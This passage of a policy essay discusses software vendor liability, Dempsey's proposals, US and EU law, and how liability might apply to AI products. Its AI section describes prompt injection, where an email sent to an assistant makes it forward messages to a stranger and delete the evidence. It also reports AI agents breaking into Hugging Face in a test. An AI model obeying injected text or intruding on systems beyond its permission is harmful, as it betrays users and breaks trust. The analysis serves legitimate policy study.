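If the government then found a common weakness that an available technique would have eliminated, the vendor would be liable. Dempsey cited as precedent the removal of Chinese switches, which began as a limit on what the Defense Department could buy. Private customers would gain no right to sue, but many would get safer software because the government mostly buys the same commercial products.

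### Removing whole classes of flaws

The most important addition to Dempsey's 2024 proposal is his reply to the usual objection that regulation impedes innovation. He argued that large vendors were the ones refusing to innovate, because they kept using old languages and methods that predictably produce the same flaws.

SQL injection is an example. A website might build a database command by joining its own text, "find the account named," to whatever a visitor types. An attacker can complete the name and add "or any other account." The traditional defense is for programmers to clean the input everywhere the program uses it, but a single omission is enough for an attacker. A safer interface accepts only commands that the programmers wrote in advance and treats what the visitor types purely as data. A programmer who forgets this and builds a command from ordinary text gets an error message while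 writing the program. Google found that designs of this kind nearly eliminated SQL injection and cross-site scripting, a similar flaw in web pages, from the software it built on them.

Programming languages can do the same for buffer overflows and other memory errors. In C and C++, programmers have to prevent these errors themselves. Rust, a newer language, prevents many of them automatically. A Rust program stops if it tries to write past the end of the memory set aside, so an attacker may be able to crash it but can't use the overflow to take control. Dempsey cited a Google estimate that memory errors accounted for 75 percent of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before the vendor knows about them. In 2022 a new version of Google's Android operating system contained 1.5 million lines of Rust, with no known memory-safety flaws in that code.

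These techniques give Dempsey a better answer to Jeff Williams and Lipner, who both say vendors can't reliably find every instance of a common error. Under the 2025 version, liability would depend on whether the vendor could have used any of several reasonably available methods that remove the whole class of error, so it wouldn't have to find every instance. A jury could judge that more easily than whether the vendor had searched hard enough, although Dempsey admits the answer may depend heavily on context.

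Old code is the main difficulty. Google alone had hundreds of millions of lines of C and C++ in active use, and researchers at Google and Apple had concluded that rewriting such code at scale was impractical. Dempsey accepted this and called the government's broad appeals to switch to memory-safe languages unrealistic. He wanted vendors to take partial measures instead, such as sandboxing, which confines a piece of software so that a flaw inside it can't do wider damage. He also mentioned research into translating old code automatically. If that succeeds, vendors will find it harder to argue that replacing old code is impractical.

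For now the argument is strongest for new products. A company that starts a program today in a language prone to memory errors should have to explain why. A company maintaining 20-year-old code has a better excuse for using such a language, but should still do something about the errors.

### What the government did instead

The Trump administration agreed with Dempsey's complaint about paperwork but did not adopt his remedy. On June 6, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which removed several parts of an order Biden had issued in his last week in office. ExecutiveGov reported that these included a requirement that vendors back their attestations with technical data.

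The new order did contain two measures close to what Dempsey wanted. It required NIST to update its framework to cover "the security of the software itself" as well as how companies develop it. It also required officials to begin changing federal purchasing rules so that, by January 4, 2027, connected consumer devices sold to the government would have to carry a federal security label. Neither of these modest measures makes a vendor liable for a flaw.

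In January 2026 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, ended the requirement that agencies collect attestations. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), he wrote that the system had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." Agencies may still use the attestation form, and they may require an inventory of a product's components. Each agency now decides what to ask of vendors. Dempsey had said much the same about compliance, but he wanted a stricter promise about the product. Vought's memo also undermined Lipner's alternative, which assumed that every agency would demand the same attestation.

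The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* in March 2026. It mentions liability once, in a promise to streamline regulations to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators and industry globally." It doesn't specify whose liability it means or whether to increase or reduce it. The surrounding words suggest reducing companies' liability, and Cybersecurity Dive connected the passage to businesses' requests for lighter regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) concludes that the strategy avoids any discussion of greater liability for American companies.

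Five days before Trump took office, the FCC ruled that telecom carriers must secure their networks and proposed that they certify their security plans every year. Dempsey predicted that the new chairman, Brendan Carr, would abandon both measures. He didn't much mind, because he thought written security plans were no substitute for secure products. In November 2025, the commission voted to roll back its rules. According to Broadband Breakfast, carriers had called them "onerous and vague," and Carr said the wiretapping law the FCC relied on did not authorize them.

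Congress has not passed a software liability law, and its recent cybersecurity proposals don't follow Dempsey's plan. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a telecom bill in September 2026 that would have a group of companies and agencies write voluntary practices within 18 months. Certification would be optional for companies. The privacy group EPIC opposes the bill. In November 2026, its director, Alan Butler, wrote in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill would reduce companies' liability and states' power to act against them. Companies also want protection from liability when they share information about vulnerabilities, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Other bills would create new liability, but for harm caused by AI systems.

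The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 190* (2026) came closer to a general standard. It would have set a standard of care for designing and selling certain interactive software, though it was not specifically about security. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told state senators that the bill could cover even hobbyists' apps. Techdirt's essay had raised a similar concern about the federal proposal. In May a Senate committee voted four to one against advancing the bill, with one abstention.

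### Liability that already exists

Companies that sell to the government can still be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false statements made to obtain federal money. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software. The Justice Department alleged that the company had falsely claimed to meet security standards and had neglected security when designing its products. The settlement did not determine whether the allegations were true.

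The government did not need to show that anyone had hacked the machines, because the alleged wrong was the false claim. In that respect the act is stricter on vendors than Dempsey's 2024 proposal, under which a customer could sue only after an attack. It is also much narrower, because a private hospital that bought the same machine could not use it to recover its own losses, and a vendor that promises nothing about security has made no false statement. The end of mandatory attestations therefore gives the government fewer statements to hold vendors to. The government can still bring this kind of case, since the sales in this one went back to 2016, long before the attestation form existed.

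### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union chose to regulate through its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the vendor is based. Products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and vendors must handle new vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Under the act's timetable, vendors have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities since September 11, 2026. Most of the other requirements apply from December 11, 2027, when regulators can begin fining companies up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

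Like Dempsey's floor, the act sets requirements for both the product and how the vendor works, but regulators enforce it instead of private plaintiffs. Regulators can act before any attack, which Dempsey's plaintiffs could not do, but the fines don't go to the victims. Compensation falls mainly under a separate EU directive on product liability. The act largely excludes open-source software that nobody sells, which addresses part of Techdirt's objection.

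Experts told The Record in 2024 that strict European rules might lead the industry to ask for milder American rules to head off stricter ones. The industry hasn't yet done so, but the most demanding European requirements don't take effect for another year. American vendors that sell in Europe will have to meet them there whatever Congress does, and may find it cheaper to build one secure product for both markets than two versions.

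## Whether vendor liability should cover AI products

Dempsey wrote about AI security before he proposed his liability standard, and he treated AI as another kind of software. In *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, published in April 2023, less than six weeks after he welcomed Biden's proposal, Dempsey (2023) argued that companies should start by assuming that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity. He was presenting a Stanford-Georgetown report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which he had signed with 16 others. He and his co-authors "hesitated to recommend any sweeping legislative action" because it wasn't clear how an AI security law would differ from cybersecurity law. They asked existing regulators to explain how their rules apply to AI security, as several had already done for AI bias.

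The report deals with adversarial attacks, which are inputs or data manipulations designed to make an AI system behave wrongly. In one experiment Dempsey has described, researchers marked up a stop sign so that a driving system read it as a 45 mph speed limit, although any person could still recognize it. Musser and colleagues give four ways in which such flaws differ from ordinary bugs:

- They come from the interaction of training data and training algorithm, so developers can't easily predict them or test every input.
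- Fixing one may mean retraining the model, which is expensive and can make it worse at its normal work. Some flaws may have no fix.
- A flaw may vanish when the developer updates the model, or exist only in one customer's version.
- People disagree about what counts as a flaw. Someone wearing sunglasses may defeat a face-recognition system without meaning to attack it.

The report found that negligence, products liability and contract law already apply to AI products, but that in almost every case the same barriers as for other software keep courts from ruling on liability for poor security. Participants in the report's workshop thought it too early for comprehensive legislation on liability for AI vulnerabilities. That position is compatible with Dempsey's support for software liability a month earlier if a general law would cover AI along with other software.

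In *Generative AI*, a paper for the trade group NetChoice, Dempsey (2023) accused OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing out language models they knew attackers could manipulate. His main example was prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. An assistant that reads a user's email might open a message telling it to forward the three most interesting emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence. Researchers had reported this kind of attack to OpenAI in May 2022. Dempsey proposed five criteria for responsible development, including that developers should not release models with serious, unmitigated risks.

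Dempsey's closest known statement on AI vendors' liability comes from a 2023 podcast, Red Clover Advisors' *The Far-Reaching Risks of the Emerging Framework for AI Deployment*. A host asked whether AI companies had any incentive to put security ahead of speed. Dempsey said he was not optimistic, blamed the whole software industry's habit of shipping first and patching later, and added that "we need to shift the liability structure." He was talking about software licenses in general. CISAC's *James X. Dempsey*, a Stanford page, lists his publications up to August 2025 but includes nothing specifically on AI vendors' liability, and he has no known later statement on it.

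### Applying Dempsey's standard to AI

Any application of his 2024 standard to AI is therefore an inference, and Dempsey might not agree with it. The easiest case would be an ordinary weakness in an AI product. A company that sold hospitals an AI system with the same default password on every copy would presumably be liable under the floor, regardless of the model inside. It also would not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, because the floor concerns only the product.

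It is harder to decide whether prompt injection belongs on the liability floor. Dempsey compared it to SQL injection, as did OpenAI in its documentation. But programmers can keep commands and data separate in a database, whereas a language model reads its developer's instructions and an attacker's email as the same kind of text. Developers can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions, but that only makes an attack less likely to work. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, still warned in July that attackers can construct inputs that produce the results they want. In 2025 Dempsey focused on weaknesses that an available technique can eliminate, and by that reasoning prompt injection would not belong on the floor.

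The customer would instead have to prove a design defect. With the email assistant, the customer would probably have a stronger case against the design of the product around the model than against the model itself. The vendor could have made the assistant ask before sending anything to a new address, or blocked it from deleting messages. These measures resemble the sandboxing Dempsey recommends for old code, since they limit the damage from a flaw without removing it. Arguing that the vendor should have trained the model better would be harder, because retraining is expensive and the version that failed might no longer exist by the time of the trial.

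The safe harbor for hard-to-detect flaws fits prompt injection poorly, because prompt injection is easy to detect. Users got around ChatGPT's restrictions within hours of its release. Vendors lack a complete fix, and Dempsey's standard doesn't make clear how to treat a well-known flaw that they cannot remove. His 2023 criteria suggest that the vendor should sometimes hold the product back, but withholding a product is not an alternative design. A workable rule would probably base liability on whether the vendor had limited what a manipulated model could do. It would also have to require the right tests. Dempsey complained that OpenAI's outside experts had examined whether GPT-4 could help hackers, but apparently not whether hackers could manipulate the model.

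Many AI failures involve no attacker. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves. Dempsey's standard would not cover such a case because there was no attacker. The CrowdStrike outage exposed the same gap in ordinary software, but the gap matters more for AI because a model can give a harmful answer while working exactly as its developer built it.

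An AI system can also be the attacker. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a test of liability for inadequate safeguards. Dempsey's proposal deals with vendors whose flawed software lets an attacker in, and doesn't address companies whose AI systems carry out the attack.

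### When AI makes flaws cheap to find

The safe harbor assumes that some flaws are too hard for a careful vendor to find, and AI is shrinking that category. AEI argued in 2026 that only the cost, time and skill needed to find flaws had protected old, insecure code, and that Anthropic's Mythos model had removed that protection. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) called the search for vulnerabilities "industrialized, continuous, and massively scalable." Anthropic reported in March 2026 that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

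AI tools that lower the cost of finding flaws could raise the standard of reasonable testing without any change in the law. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million loss, for an expected loss of $100,000. The vendor could reasonably skip a $300,000 expert review to find the flaw, but should run an AI search that would find it for $5,000. Attackers can use the same tools, so P rises as B falls. A careful vendor might soon be expected to catch even the flaw in the third MOVEit example, which depended on a split-second coincidence.

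How fast the standard should rise is less clear. Choi (2024) says in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the law doesn't require developers to use cutting-edge research that isn't well established in practice, but doesn't excuse them just because their whole industry lags behind. Access also matters, because a court could hardly blame a vendor for failing to use a tool it couldn't get. Anthropic restricted Mythos, then released a slimmed-down version called Fable on June 9, 2026. Three days later, new US export controls led the company to disable Fable worldwide, and the government took another 18 days to reverse its decision.

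Cheap searches could also swamp small developers with reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer tool curl, ended its payments for vulnerability reports after a flood of worthless ones, many of them written with AI. Accurate reports create a different problem, because a vendor that has received one can no longer easily call the flaw hard to detect, and if the flaw remains unfixed, a customer could present the report as proof of carelessness. If three developers receive 400 reports in a week, they need time to sort them and fix the worst flaws first. A safe harbor could give them that time and set shorter deadlines for large companies. The vulnerability clearinghouse that the White House set up in July 2026 could help if it removes duplicates and false alarms before reports reach developers.

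### Products liability, negligence or less liability

Law professors disagree about whether courts should judge the AI product or the people who built it. Sharkey prefers to judge the product, because outsiders can rarely see how AI companies work. She also expects lawsuits to produce information. Drug companies learn about some side effects only after millions of people take a drug, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to keep looking. She thinks lawsuits could give AI companies the same incentive while regulators are still learning what to require.

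Sharkey would treat a mass-market chatbot as a product because every customer gets essentially the same model. A model adapted to one law firm's work might be closer to a service. She also argues that a model's developer may be liable for harm caused by products other companies build on it, much as the maker of a defective component can be. In the email example, the customer might therefore sue both the company that sold the assistant and the developer of its model.

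Choi worries that judging the product lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. He would ask whether they took enough care in designing, testing and maintaining it. He doubts that ordinary software has a single standard of care, but sees some reason to hope for one in AI, because commercial developers are relatively few and use similar methods. He suggests treating them, until their practices settle, like doctors, who are not negligent if they follow an established school of practice. This would leave room for experiment, but it would also protect developers whose shared habits are poor. Choi is less sympathetic to the excuse that nobody could foresee a malicious prompt, since courts have sometimes found hijackers foreseeable.

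Neither approach removes the economic loss rule, the main obstacle for Dempsey's business customers. Legislation would still have to do that.

Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* goes further than either scholar, proposing the strict liability that tort law applies to unusually dangerous activities. Choi argues that strict liability encourages safety only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise it only penalizes them, which may suit people who think AI isn't ready for release.

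Opponents argue that liability would slow innovation. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) points out that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and cell phone towers all had legal protection from tort claims, and that software has mostly escaped them too. The vaccine and launch examples offer AI companies limited support because the government checked safety in advance in both cases. Vaccine makers needed the Food and Drug Administration's authorization and SpaceX needs launch licenses, but the United States has no comparable approval process for AI models. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the narrower argument that special rules for new technologies entrench large companies and displace established legal principles. That is a reason to prefer a general software law, or ordinary tort law, to a separate regime for AI, but not to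 exempt AI from both.

### The law in December 2026

American courts have begun to treat some AI applications as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and because the case involved a death, it offers little guidance on claims for financial losses. But it fits a wider trend. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cites two recent social media verdicts as signs that tort law is expanding into consumer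 relationships that contracts used to govern.

Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would classify AI systems as products, let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings, and limit the use of contracts to avoid liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have since called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models or when AI agents carry out cyberattacks. These proposals would cover harms that Dempsey's standard leaves out, but only for AI.

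The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Vendors cannot disclaim liability under it. A court deciding whether a product is defective can consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale. A vendor also cannot reduce what it owes because a hacker exploited the defect.

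The directive, however, allows only individuals to claim compensation. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Other laws cover leaks of personal data. Dempsey wants vendors to be liable to "businesses and other users that suffer losses." If hackers shut down a hospital through a defect in its software, an injured patient could sue the vendor under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.
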